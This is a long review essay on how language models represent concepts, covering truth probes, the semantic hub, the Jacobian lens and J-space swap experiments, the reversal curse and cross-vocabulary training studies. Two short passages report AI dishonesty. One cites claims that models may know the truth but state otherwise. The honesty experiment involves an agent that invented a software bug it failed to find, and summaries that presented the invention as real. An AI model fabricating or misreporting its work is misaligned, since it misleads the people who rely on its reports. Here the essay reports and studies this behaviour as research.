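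So the signal that can be read in every domain steers the model the wrong way, at least on this test. One explanation is that the general direction is only a sum of specific directions, and the model uses only those. Another is that the test was unfair to the general direction, which the researchers had extracted from data that included sycophantic lies. The direction for sycophancy alone did even more harm. The questions were also all factual, and many of the specific directions came from datasets of facts. Nobody steered a moral judgement, so the result doesn't show what the general direction does in the human domain.

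Whether such a signal counts as shared depends on whether we are asking what a probe can read or what the model uses. Ying and colleagues define a truth direction by what a probe can read, and by that definition the model has one direction for both physics and ethics. Any later neuron could also apply the probe's weights and read both domains at once. But the model may not use what a probe can read. Tiwari and colleagues found that much of what a truth probe read in Gemma was not used by the model.

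*Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) explains that earlier work had found probes to be often more accurate than a model's own outputs, and that some researchers inferred the model was lying, since it seemed to know the truth but say something else. Liu and colleagues looked for other reasons that probes and outputs might disagree. According to Poulis and colleagues, they found that probes are often simply better calibrated when the output is uncertain. A probe trained on thousands of labels may also combine weak clues that the model itself never combines, in which case its accuracy comes partly from its own training.

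Failure to steer a model with a truth signal is weak evidence that the model doesn't use that signal. Adding the same vector to every activation is a crude intervention, and a model might use a general truth signal to judge statements but not to recall names. A better test would patch the signal across domains. Researchers could take the difference between the activations for "Copper conducts electricity" and "Copper does not conduct electricity" along the general truth direction, add it to the activations for a false moral verdict, and ask the model whether the verdict is right. They could then do the reverse with a difference taken from moral verdicts. If the answers changed as much as they do with a difference from the same domain, the model would be using one truth signal in both domains. If only differences from the same domain had an effect, the probes would be detecting a similarity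 between two signals that the model uses separately.

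## Evidence for a common format that many processes can read

Truth is only one kind of content, and if physical and human knowledge share a format in any broad sense, that format must carry many concepts that many processes can use. Researchers can test this by changing a concept inside a model and checking whether the abilities that depend on it change together. They have done this across languages, kinds of data and tasks, but not across physical and human concepts, so most of the evidence applies to the two domains only by analogy.

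### Different inputs in a shared space

*The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (Wu, Yu et al., 2025) proposes that language models map different kinds of input into one shared space in their middle layers. The name comes from a neuroscience theory that a hub in the brain connects what we know about a thing from sight, sound and other sources. If the hypothesis is right, inputs with similar meanings should have similar vectors in the middle layers, even when the inputs look nothing alike.

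The team found this first for sentences with the same meaning in different languages. They read the middle layers with the logit lens, which takes the weights that normally turn the last layer's vector into token scores and applies them to an earlier layer's vector. The resulting words tended to be in the dominant language of the model's training data, such as English, even when the input was in another language. Arithmetic expressions, code, images and sounds also tended to produce words in that language. When the researchers intervened in the shared space using one kind of data, the model's outputs for other kinds changed predictably, so the model seems to use this space.

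Code and images reach a model in very different forms from English prose, so the study is good evidence that different starting formats don't prevent a common one later. But a picture of a dog and the word "dog" have the same content, as do a sentence and its translation, so a common format for them is only weak evidence of a common format for different subjects, such as dogs and grudges.

### The Jacobian lens

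The logit lens assumes that every layer uses the same coordinates as the last one, which makes its output mostly unreadable in earlier layers. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic corrected for this with a new method, the Jacobian lens. For each layer ℓ, they calculated a matrix:

J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

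Here h(ℓ, t) is the residual stream at layer ℓ and token position t, and h(final, t′) is the stream at the last layer, at the same position or a later one. The fraction is a table of rates. Each entry gives the change in one number of the final vector when one number of the earlier vector rises slightly. The team averaged these tables over positions and over a thousand passages of ordinary text. To read a vector h from layer ℓ, they then calculated:

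lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J(ℓ) h))

J(ℓ) converts the vector into the last layer's coordinates, "norm" rescales it, and W, the same weights that the logit lens uses, gives each word a score. The softmax turns the scores into proportions that add up to 1. The output is a ranked list of the words that the vector makes the model more likely to produce, now or later.

The averaging separates a concept from its uses in particular sentences. Suppose we slightly strengthen a pattern of activity in ten passages. The score for "Paris" rises by 3 in one passage, which asks for a capital city, and doesn't change in the other nine. The score for "France" rises by 1 in eight of the ten. The averages are 0.3 for "Paris" and 0.8 for "France", so the lens's main label for the pattern is "France".

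Each token has its own vector at each layer, which is its row in the matrix W J(ℓ). The vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so some combination of these vectors can usually reproduce any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore defined the J-space as everything that a small number of these vectors, usually up to 25, can produce when added in positive amounts.

Whether an activation lies in the J-space depends on how many words we allow. For example, suppose the stream has two numbers and the vocabulary has three words: "hot" at (1, 0), "angry" at (0, 1) and "fiery" at (0.8, 0.6). If we allow only one word at a time, the J-space consists of three rays from the origin, and the activation (2, 1) lies on none of them. The nearest point in the J-space is 2.2 times "fiery", or (1.76, 1.32), which leaves a remainder of (0.24, −0.32). If we allow two words, 2 times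 "hot" plus 1 times "angry" reproduces the activation exactly, so it lies in the J-space.

In this example, nearly all of the activation is in the J-space, but in Claude, the J-space part never accounts for more than a tenth of the variation in the residual stream.

### Swapping one concept for another

The team tested whether Claude uses these word vectors by swapping one for another. One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". To answer, Claude has to identify the animal, although the word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers. When the team replaced the "spider" vector with the "ant" vector, Claude's answer changed from 8 to 6.

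Another prompt connects this work with the semantic hub. When the researchers asked Claude in Chinese for the opposite of "small", the lens showed the English words "big" and "bigger" in the middle layers. After they replaced the vectors for these English words with those for "long" and "longer", Claude answered with the Chinese word for "long".

The team repeated the test on 50 prompts that each needed one unspoken step, choosing a replacement at random from the same category. The answer changed to match the replacement on 70 percent of prompts for both Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5, and on 54 percent for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

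The vector for "spider" might already contain some of the vector for "8", in which case the swap would have changed the answer directly. To check this, the researchers also swapped the answers themselves. Swaps of the unspoken step took effect earlier in the network, by a median of about 17 percent of its depth, so Claude seems to represent the animal first and then use it to find the number of legs.

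Claude might also have been able to get the same concept from outside the J-space. To find out, the researchers built concept vectors without using the lens. They recorded Claude's activity just before it responded to requests such as "Tell me about France" and subtracted the average for a hundred other concepts. They then split each vector into a J-space part, which up to 16 word vectors could reproduce, and a remainder. The J-space part accounted for a median of only 6 to 7 percent of the vector's variance.

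The researchers used these parts to repeat the test in which Claude chose and named a sport, and they also tested other categories. For the questions with an unspoken step, they built the vectors from prompts that implied the same concept in different ways. The J-space held about 10 to 15 percent of the variance of those vectors. The last column of the table shows what happened when they also prevented the concept from re-entering the J-space in later layers.

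| Successful swaps | Word vectors | Part inside the J-space | Part outside | Part outside, re-entry blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming a chosen item (new item among the top five outputs) | 88% | 59% | 5% | 0% |
| Using an unspoken step (new answer is the top output) | 60% | 61% | 28% | 6% |

In the naming test, the team rescaled every change to the same size, so the small part's greater effect wasn't due to a larger change. The part outside the J-space had little effect, and most of that effect also depended on the J-space.

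This is strong evidence that Claude has a format it can use both to name a concept and to reason with it. But the format accounts for only a small share of the variance in how Claude represents each concept. Variance is not the same as information, so we can't conclude that 93 percent of what Claude knows about France lies elsewhere. Still, the swaps would have worked just as well if the rest of the representation used one code for physical concepts and another for human ones.

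### One swap and several processes

Correctly answering how many legs a spider has requires only one process that can read "spider". If the format is common, many processes should be able to use the same vector, an arrangement neuroscientists call broadcast. Gurnee and colleagues tested this with prompts that ask different things about the same subject, such as the capital of France, the language most people there speak, and the continent it is on. They replaced the vector for "France" with the one for "China" in the same way each time, and Claude gave China's capital, language and continent.

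The full test used four countries, four months, four animals and four number words, with four questions for each category. Each question allowed 12 swaps, for a total of 192. The answer that fitted the new subject ranked first in 76 cases, or 40 percent. Doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101 cases, or 53 percent.

Success rates differed greatly between categories. At normal strength, swaps between countries worked in 42 of 48 cases, and swaps between number words in none of 48. Swaps within the months and animals categories worked in 34 of 96 cases combined, more often for months than for animals. So the evidence for broadcast is very good for countries and much weaker for the other categories.

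The swaps mostly failed where the original word vector had been only weakly active. Claude may process small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them in the J-space along directions that don't match the words "three" or "four". A different experiment shows that numbers can at least sometimes be broadcast, because different operations read the same swapped-in number. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, and the lens showed the intermediate results 21 and 42 before the answer, 49. Swapping 21 for 63 greatly raised the probability of 133 (63 × 2 + 7), and swapping 42 for 63 greatly raised the probability of 70 (63 + 7).

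The researchers also looked for signs of broadcast in the model's weights. In the middle layers, the next MLP amplified word vectors up to about ten times as much as random directions, while it barely amplified the vectors written by single neurons. The method itself probably produces some of this difference, since the lens selects vectors by their effect on later layers. The evidence from attention is harder to explain that way. A small set of attention heads copied word vectors faithfully from one token position to others, and the team found no comparable set for the same vectors after a random rotation.

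The researchers inserted a concept into Claude's activity and asked Claude whether it had noticed an unusual thought. Switching off the top 1 percent of these heads reduced the rate at which Claude named the concept from 54 to 9 percent, while switching off the same number of other heads didn't lower it. On ordinary text, switching off the top heads changed Claude's most likely next token at only 5 percent of positions, compared with 2 percent for the other heads.

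The team also compared each neuron's input weights with equal numbers of word vectors and vectors from neighbouring neurons. The best match was a word vector for 60 to 65 percent of neurons in the middle layers, compared with about 15 percent in earlier layers. If the same held in the models that Han and colleagues studied, many of the physical and social neurons in those models would take input from this format, but nobody has checked.

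### What runs without the J-space

Claude doesn't need the J-space for every task. Gurnee and colleagues gave it a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. When they asked what language the passage was in, Claude answered "French". When they asked for a famous author in that language, its answer changed from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. It also still detected an inserted French sentence. Eight passages gave much the same results.

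The word "Spanish" appeared in the J-space about equally often in all these tasks, even though only some of them depended on it. A concept's presence in the J-space is therefore not evidence that the model is using it there.

Other information enters the J-space only when a question requires it. When Claude continues a text with short lines, it has to track their length to know where to break them. While it did this, the lens showed no numbers, and swapping every count in the forties for one in the sixties didn't move the line break. When the researchers asked how long the lines were, the count appeared in the J-space and Claude answered 46. The same swap now changed the answer to 65. When they asked for the first letter of the count, which requires a further step, Claude answered "F", for "forty-six", and the swap changed this to "S".

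Similarly, Claude could complete a sentence with a suitable adjective while the word "adjective" was absent from the J-space. When Claude was asked what part of speech would come next, the word appeared there as Claude read the same sentence.

Claude seems to represent properties such as programming language and tense in two ways. When researchers told it to imagine that some JavaScript code was written in Python, the word "Python" rose sharply in the J-space, but a probe for the programming language that used only activity outside the J-space hardly changed. The probe did respond to real Python code. Conversely, a sentence in the past tense strongly activated a probe for tense, while the word "past" remained far down the lens's list.

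This is direct evidence that one model can hold the same kind of information in separate codes. But the codes differ by use, with one for routine prediction and the other for answering questions and deliberate reasoning. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes related work by Bogdan and Lindsey, who found that models represent a person's name or traits differently depending on whether the text is currently about that person or mentioned them earlier. The model could use only the "current" representation to answer explicit questions, so content in the other format was inaccessible for that purpose, even though both formats concerned the same people.

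Routine processing outside the J-space resembles encapsulation, but the separation is not fixed, since asking the right question brings the line count into the J-space. The researchers haven't identified what causes information to enter the J-space, and they can't predict which tasks will need it there.

To measure how much depends on the J-space, researchers removed the ten most active word vectors at each token position, sparing words that Sonnet 4.5 was about to output. The model did about as well as before on multiple-choice knowledge questions, on finding answers in a passage, and on judging whether a text was positive or negative. Its accuracy on questions with an unspoken step fell almost to zero in the heaviest version of this removal. Its translations, summaries and sonnets became worse than those of the smaller Haiku 4.5. Its performance on mathematical word problems dropped much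 less if it could write out its steps, probably because it could then keep intermediate results in the text.

Claude could still do some demanding tasks in these experiments, so the results are more mixed than Anthropic's summary that Claude "lost its higher-order cognitive functions". Claude could also still judge sentiment, which means that it can make at least some judgements about human attitudes without the common format.

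### How many ideas fit at once

Even with a common format, a model might fail to use two domains together if the format had no room for both. On average, about 25 word vectors were active at a time in the middle layers, but several of them often belonged to one idea. To count separate ideas, Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude lists of 80 words. When the words were unrelated, only about six of those it had read so far were present at any point, and only one or two in any single layer. When all the words were animals, nearly the whole list was present after the first few, including animals Claude hadn't reached yet, so Claude was evidently representing the category. When the list switched to colours, a single colour word displaced most of the animals.

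The team also asked Claude to think about two things while it copied an unrelated sentence. Thoughts of citrus fruits and farm animals shared token positions at a rate of 46 percent, close to the 53 percent expected if they were independent. A thought of citrus fruits and the result of 3² − 2 shared positions at a rate of only 9 percent, compared with an expected 29 percent. The share of trials in which the result appeared anywhere in the J-space also fell, from 95 to 72 percent.

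So two ideas can be active together more easily than an idea and a calculation. If Claude had to decide whether Ana will climb the ladder, "cracked" and "terrified" could both be active at once, but working out whether the rung can bear her weight might briefly displace "terrified". Claude might still be able to combine the two, because attention can retrieve what the model represented at an earlier token.

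### Physical and human concepts in the J-space

No experiment in the study compares physical with human concepts. In the broadcast test, the researchers replaced countries only with other countries and animals only with other animals. They never replaced a physical concept with an emotion or a norm to see whether the same process could read both.

Words from both domains appear in the J-space. In one example, a user said that their pain was gone after taking Tylenol. The lens showed words such as "safe" when the dose was a standard 1,000 milligrams, and "unsafe" and "dangerous" when it was 8,000 milligrams, a dangerous overdose. In nine other prompts, the user mentioned a death in passing while asking for practical advice, and words such as "sorry" and "grief" ranked at or near the top before Claude began its reply.

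These examples are weaker evidence for a common format than they seem, because the lens uses the same formula to provide a vector for every token in the vocabulary. "Copper" and "shame" each get one, however differently the model represents them. Even if the model stored human concepts in a separate format and converted them into words only when producing output, those words could still appear in the lens's results. To establish a common format, we need evidence that the model uses both kinds of vector in its reasoning.

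There is some evidence for each domain separately. Claude used the word vector to find the number of legs on a spider, which is a physical fact. For the human domain, the best evidence comes from an experiment on honesty. The researchers trained Haiku 4.5 to write an ethical reflection whenever someone interrupted a task to ask for one. They then had it summarise an AI agent's progress, without interruption, from transcripts in which the agent had failed to find a software bug and had invented one. On a scale from 0 (openly admitting the invention) to 1 (presenting it as real), Haiku's average score fell from 0.25 to 0.07 after the training. Words such as "ethical" and "honestly" had become more active in its J-space. When the researchers removed 176 of these word vectors, the score rose to 0.22. Removing them from the original model had no effect.

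Concepts about norms in the J-space can therefore change what a model does. The experiment also comes close to showing joint use, since an honest summary depends on both what happened to the code and a norm about reporting it. But software is only loosely part of the physical domain, and the researchers altered only the ethical words. They didn't test whether the effect of those words depended on the facts about the code.

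The domains may also depend on the J-space to different degrees, with feelings harder to write about without it than events. The researchers asked Claude to describe a person's experience at a particular moment, such as opening a letter from a friend they had not heard from in years. With part of the J-space removed, the descriptions remained detailed but read more like a log of events, with much less about how the moment felt. Changes of the same size to other activity had little effect. However, the researchers didn't ask for similarly rich descriptions of physical things, such as the heat and noise of a foundry, so vivid description of any kind might need the J-space.

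The existing method could test the two domains directly. Researchers could ask the model for a stronger word than "warm", expecting "hot". They could then swap "warm" for "annoyed" in the J-space, as they swapped France for China, and check whether the answer becomes "angry". If it did, whatever finds the stronger word could take input from either domain in the same format. The model might still have separate processes for heat and anger, each reading the J-space and responding only to its own words. A failed swap would be harder to interpret, because swaps between animals often failed too.

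### What single words leave out

The lens can identify only concepts whose names are single tokens. "Blackmail" has no vector of its own in Claude, so the lens shows the fragment "black", just as it shows "phot" for "photosynthesis". Longer or rarer words in either domain could be missing for the same reason, and a comparison of the domains would be unfair if a larger share of one domain's words were single tokens.

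Gurnee and colleagues partly solved this problem with a second method, which builds a vector for a whole word from passages that lead up to it. When they used it to swap Tchaikovsky for Beethoven, Claude changed its answer about the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from Russian to German. The method worked about equally well for words of one to four tokens, but it sometimes showed the final answer too early instead of the intermediate steps.

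The lens also lists concepts without showing how they fit together. If it shows "Ana", "Ben", "furious" and "scratch", we can't tell who is furious or whether the scratch is on a car or an arm. Claude may well represent those connections in some way that the lens misses. It would need them to use the concepts together, since a model that has "terrified" and "cracked" in a common format still has to connect "terrified" with Ana and "cracked" with the rung.

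Some content may not suit words. The star positions that Berdnikov and Liokumovich found on a sphere have no single-word names, and neither does the exact layout of a room. The researchers suggest that Claude's common format may consist of words because Claude can output only words, and that a model that also produced images might develop a visual part. If so, physical knowledge about shapes and places could be harder to put into the common format than knowledge about people, much of which people already express in words, though nobody has measured this.

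### Comparison with the human brain

The study borrowed its central idea from global workspace theory in neuroscience. According to this theory, the brain has many specialised processors that work separately, and we become conscious of something when it enters a shared workspace that they can all read. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory, reviewed the findings in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). They welcomed the J-space as a close parallel to the human workspace but raised several objections. Some of these objections matter for the question of formats, although whether Claude is conscious does not.

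In the brain, information enters the workspace suddenly and completely, an effect called ignition. Dehaene and Naccache did not think the study had fully demonstrated this. While they were writing, the Anthropic team added an experiment that mixed the input vectors for two countries in varying proportions. In early layers, Claude's activity reflected the mixture. From about 38 percent of the way through the network, it mostly settled on one country or the other. This result is closer to ignition, but the experiment used only country names. Dehaene and Naccache accept that a concept can vary in intensity once it is in the workspace, and they note that Claude's representations of emotion vary continuously. Without such variation, a common format would represent degrees of heat and anger badly.

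They also point out that the human workspace probably relies on specialised neurons with long connections, while the J-space is a set of directions in the same units that carry everything else. This makes little difference to the claim about formats, because a common format needs only directions that other processes can read.

Their objection about feedback matters more. Activity in the human workspace can circulate and influence the processes that produced it. In a transformer, information passes through the layers in one direction. If Claude works out in a late layer that Ana is terrified, a process in an earlier layer can't use that conclusion until Claude has written something down and read it back. Two processes could therefore share a format and still fail to work together because one finished too late. Dehaene and Naccache suggest that the many layers, and the loop through written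 text, may partly make up for the missing feedback.

Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge another gap in the comparison. In the theory, the workspace connects processors that can't otherwise share information. The study found a format that many processes read, but did not show that the activity outside it divides into such processors. The J-space would bridge physical and human knowledge only if the two were otherwise separate, and the partly distinct neurons that Han and colleagues found don't establish that.

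Most of these experiments used Anthropic's own models, whose weights are not public. Neel Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind team that studies the internals of language models, independently replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model, according to the introduction to *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues). Anthropic has also released code for the Jacobian lens, and the public website Neuronpedia hosts a version for open models. Researchers outside the company could therefore run experiments such as replacing "warm" with "annoyed" on open models.

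## Training experiments in which models store the same thing twice

Knowledge can enter a common format only if the model retrieves it from its weights, and models often fail to retrieve what they have learned. A model may answer a question in German but not in Hindi, or name the place where a band first played but not the band that first played there. One explanation is that the model stores a fact separately for each form in which the fact appeared in training. These forms differ in language or presentation but have the same subject, so the failures are evidence about the physical and human domains only by analogy.

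### Facts that models recall in only one form

Tobias Meister usually dubs Brad Pitt in German, a fact that German websites often mention and others rarely do. In *ECLeKTic*, Goldman, Shaham and colleagues (2025) tested eight models on 384 such facts. Each came from a Wikipedia article that existed in only one of 12 languages, and the team asked about it in all 12. When Gemini 2.0 Pro answered a question correctly in the article's language, it also answered correctly in another language 65 percent of the time. Transfer was easiest between languages with the same script. Indonesian is unrelated to the European languages in the test but shares their alphabet, and transfer worked about as well for it as for them.

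The models could use information across languages when it was in the prompt. Gemini 2.0 Flash's overall success rate rose from 34.5 to 94.3 percent when the researchers included the original article text in its own language. Naming the source language and the article's title instead raised it to 47.4 percent, so the model could recall some of the missing facts when given a cue.

These models are old, but *Are Multilingual Models Actually Improving?* (2026) reports that progress on this test has stalled while scores on multilingual reasoning have risen. It also finds that models transfer more when they can think before answering, perhaps because they can first translate the question into English. In *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026), approaching a question through other languages improved transfer by up to 21 percent.

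Wikipedia is only a rough guide to what a model has read in each language. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) controlled this more directly by removing certain entities from the Persian training text, and found that little of what the model learned about them in English was available in Persian. According to earlier work summarised in *Skill Issue* (2026), a model that knows a fact in two languages may have stored it twice. But a wrong answer doesn't necessarily mean that the knowledge is stored separately. *Rethinking Cross-lingual Gaps from a Statistical Viewpoint* (2025) argues that if knowledge learned in one language were inaccessible in another, answers in the target language should be systematically biased, whereas answers that only vary more would suggest a different cause.

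Similar failures occur within one language. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it after reading the article up to that point, and as known if the model could answer four questions about it without the article. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95 to 98 percent of the facts but failed to recall 26 to 34 percent without thinking first.

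Part of this gap comes from the definitions. A fact counted as stored after one success on either of two tasks, but it counted as known only after success on all four questions. The article also provided about a hundred words of cues. But the definitions can't explain why the gap was larger for obscure facts. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5 percent of the facts from the most visited articles and 94.5 percent of those from the least visited. It directly recalled 84.6 percent of the stored facts from the first group and 63.3 percent of those from the second.

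In models designed to think before answering, thinking recovered 40 to 65 percent of the stored facts that the models couldn't recall directly, but at most 20 percent of the facts they hadn't stored.

### The reversal curse

The best-known failure of this kind is the reversal curse. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3 extra training on invented facts such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". When a prompt gave the description first, as in training, the model named the right person 96.7 percent of the time. When the model had to supply the description from the name, its accuracy was 0.1 percent. GPT-4 had similar trouble with real people. It could name a parent of 79 percent of the celebrities in a list of 1,000, but it identified the celebrity from the parent's name only 33 percent of the time. Models could easily reverse a fact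 if it was in the prompt.

Models trained in the standard way still have this problem. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) found that such models, including Google's Gemma 3 4B, gave almost no right answers when asked to reverse a fact they had seen in only one order. The gap is smaller on facts from Wikipedia, which a model may have read in both orders. Of the facts it had stored, GPT-5 recalled 82.9 percent when the question followed the article's order and 74 percent when the question reversed it. Thinking reduced this gap from 9 points to 2. Reverse questions were no harder than direct ones in multiple-choice form, which Calderon and colleagues take as evidence that models store the association in both directions. But a model that sees "Oasis" among the options could also recall where Oasis first played and check that against the question,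 which needs only the original direction.

Researchers can largely prevent the reversal curse by training models on text in both forward and reversed order, as Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) did in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) also found that training on both orders nearly removes the difference between the two directions. It attributes the curse to word order rather than to a failure to understand inverse relations.

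A model that passes the reversal test may still store one fact twice. Coda-Forno and colleagues studied two training methods that hide words and make the model fill them in. Both methods let models reverse facts they had seen in only one order. But accuracy fell to zero if training never required the model to predict the first name from the second, so the models seem to have learned the reverse direction as a separate task.

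The researchers then compared the models' activity just before they answered a forward question and its reverse. The two patterns were far apart, and a linear probe could not reliably distinguish the step between them from the step to some other fact. This fits two separate entries, but the comparison is not quite fair because the two questions have different answers. Activity just before "Oasis" should differ from activity just before "the Boardwalk" even if both answers come from one stored fact. Coda-Forno and colleagues also note that they didn't rule out a nonlinear map between the two patterns.

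### The same text in several vocabularies

Failures of recall suggest separate storage but can't establish it, because nobody knows exactly what a large model has read or how often. In *Language models struggle with compartmentalization*, Howe and Wingate (2026) built a setting where they controlled both. They define compartmentalization as a model's failure to recognise that several presentations share an underlying structure, so it relearns some or all of that structure for each one.

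The researchers started with a vocabulary of 16,384 tokens and made up to eight copies of it, each with its own numbers. If "copper conducts electricity" is 812, 4071, 950 in the first vocabulary, it is 17196, 20455, 17334 in the second, because every number is 16,384 higher. They wrote an equal share of ordinary web text in each vocabulary and trained models to predict the next token. Token 17196 occurs in the same contexts as token 812, so a model could reuse everything it had learned about one for the other. But the two tokens start with unrelated random vectors, so the model can learn that they match only from their contexts. *The Role of Language Imbalance in Cross-lingual Generalisation* (2024) had used an equivalent setup to study languages.

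The researchers measured progress by the loss, which is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A loss of 4.5 corresponds to a typical probability of about 1.1 percent. For any target loss L, they calculated

slowdown = (training steps to reach L with several vocabularies) / (training steps to reach L with one)

For a model with 41.9 million parameters and a target of 4.5, eight vocabularies gave a slowdown of 5.0. We'd expect a slowdown of eight if the model shared nothing between vocabularies and needed as many examples in each as it would need with only one. The lower figure may mean that the model shared a little, or only that a model can learn nearly as much from a training step with fewer examples in each vocabulary.

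Models with more vocabularies still had a higher loss after training on 131 billion tokens, far more text than models this small normally get. This held at all six model sizes, from 1.1 million to about a billion parameters. The models seem to have filled their limited capacity with copies of the same information. To test this explanation, the researchers replaced the text in one of two vocabularies with random tokens. The model then learned the English in the other vocabulary as efficiently as a model with only one. It learned English less efficiently when the second vocabulary held Russian text, which has structure to learn.

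### Two ways to get a single store

Perhaps these networks simply can't handle several vocabularies with one store of knowledge. Howe and Wingate ruled this out in two ways.

First, they gave each token and its copies the same starting vector, so "copper" began with identical numbers in every vocabulary, though training could then change each copy separately. These models learned as efficiently as a model with one vocabulary, and their final loss was no higher.

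Second, they took a model trained on one vocabulary for a million steps and duplicated the vectors it used to read and write each token. Loss rose briefly, but within 20,000 more steps, or 2 percent of the original training, the model performed as well in two, four or eight vocabularies as it had in one.

Some weight settings therefore let a model handle every vocabulary with the same internal processing. Training can reach these settings from a favourable starting point, but ordinary training from random vectors did not.

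### Learning to translate without sharing

The researchers next gave the models an obvious clue by including the same passage twice in part of the training data, first in one vocabulary and then in another, with a marker to show that this was a translation. A model that can translate should predict the second version almost perfectly.

The models quickly learned to translate between vocabularies. In models with 14.7 million parameters, not counting the extra vocabularies, the loss on the second half fell below 0.04 within about 60,000 of the million steps, which corresponds to a typical probability of 96 percent for the correct token. But for most numbers of vocabularies, learning to translate did not reduce the extra loss that separate vocabularies caused on ordinary text, and sometimes that loss rose slightly.

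This could happen because translation requires a dictionary but no knowledge of copper. To translate "copper" in "copper conducts electricity", a model can find the matching position in the first half, read token 812, and output 17196. When the model is later given "copper conducts" in the second vocabulary alone, it has no first half to copy from. It must predict "electricity" from what it has learned about token 17196, and the dictionary doesn't help unless the model also uses it to look up what it has learned about token 812. Howe and Wingate did not trace the mechanism, so this is only one possibility.

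### The threshold at eight vocabularies

With eight vocabularies, translation data did help. The loss on ordinary text stayed high until translation pairs made up a large enough share of the data, then dropped sharply. The same happened in models with about a billion parameters, whose results the researchers compared with a model that had one vocabulary:

| Translation pairs in the data | Extra loss with two vocabularies | Extra loss with eight vocabularies |
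|---|---|---|
| A quarter or less | Rises from 0.15 towards 0.24 as the share grows | 0.35 to 0.44 |
| Half or more | Up to 0.24 | 0.19 to 0.24 |

Howe and Wingate don't identify the cause. One untested possibility is that separate dictionaries require too many maps between vocabularies. Translating directly among eight vocabularies takes 8 × 7 = 56 maps, one for each direction between each pair, while a common code takes only 16, one into it and one out of it for each vocabulary. With two vocabularies, direct translation takes two maps and a common code takes four. But a common code already needs fewer maps with four vocabularies (8 against 12), so the count could explain why more vocabularies favour sharing, but not why the change comes at eight.

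The threshold of eight vocabularies also depends on weight decay, a common training setting that keeps pulling a model's weights towards zero. When three quarters of the data were translation pairs, weight decay lowered the threshold to six. The loss with six vocabularies fell to about 4.07, compared with 3.93 for a single vocabulary. With five, it stayed at about 4.34 however strong the weight decay was. Storing the same structure six times probably takes more weight in total than storing it once, which may explain why weight decay favoured sharing, but it made almost no difference without translation data.

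When the loss with six vocabularies fell, the vectors for the same text in different vocabularies did not clearly become more similar. A researcher who measured only cosine similarity could have missed the improvement.

The team also tried rewarding the model directly for producing similar activity when the same text appeared in two vocabularies. This removed 83 to 84 percent of the extra loss with six or eight vocabularies, 26 percent with four, and none with two. When the model had to tell apart 512 passages at a time instead of 32, the reward removed about 43 percent with two vocabularies, so this method can help unify two vocabularies, though it is harder than with more.

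### Two languages and two formats

Howe and Wingate measured how much models share between two real presentations, which are less artificial than renumbered vocabularies. They compared a model trained on a single presentation, a model trained on both in a normal vocabulary, and a model trained on both in separate vocabularies. The second model shares a lot if it performs like the first, and little if it performs like the third. If it does worse than the third, the presentations are interfering with each other.

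In experiments on English and Chinese Wikipedia with models of 87 to 620 million parameters, the normal bilingual model was much closer to the one with separate vocabularies than to the one trained only on English. The difference between the two bilingual models also shrank during training. This suggests that small models share little between languages early in training, but the runs were short, especially for the larger models, and the researchers make no claim about what happens later.

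Their other experiment used 15,000 invented people. A 35-million-parameter model learned facts such as each person's birthplace from short biographies, from questions and answers, or from both. When it learned only from biographies, it could complete 83.8 percent of the facts in a biography. Adding the questions and answers reduced this to 51.5 percent if the two formats had separate vocabularies, and to 18.8 percent if they shared one. In both cases, the model answered nearly all the questions correctly.

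The two formats contained the same facts, so a model that stored each fact once should have lost little by learning both. Using a common vocabulary made the competition worse, so separate tokens can't be the only obstacle to sharing. However, the researchers chose the number of people to strain the model's capacity. A larger model might have room for both formats and lose no accuracy, whether or not it stored the facts twice.

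### From one billion to seven billion parameters

Howe and Wingate's largest models are tiny by current standards, and they ran most of their experiments only once. In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026) applied the method to models with up to 7 billion parameters and measured accuracy on facts instead of loss. They mixed 2,048 invented facts into the training text, such as that a company called Cultramive sells silver-plated bicycles, and controlled how many times each fact appeared in each language. They then estimated how much one exposure to a fact raised accuracy in the other language, as a percentage of how much it raised accuracy in the same language.

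With two copies of English in separate vocabularies, the result was −2.6 percent for a model with 360 million parameters and −1.5 percent for one with 7 billion, both effectively zero. Training on a fact in one copy did not improve answers in the other at either size.

The researchers also compared the vectors that the smaller model had learned for each token and its copy. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, their similarity was only 0.012. But when the researchers fitted a linear map to 80 percent of the tokens and applied it to the rest, the similarity rose to 0.56. The model had built two stores with much the same structure, and a separately fitted map could partly translate between them, but the model itself had not connected them.

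When the two copies shared the most frequent 2 percent of tokens, which made up half the text, an exposure in one copy was worth 59.9 percent of an exposure in the other. Transfer fell back to zero when both copies used the same token numbers for different words, so the shared tokens had to mean the same thing in both.

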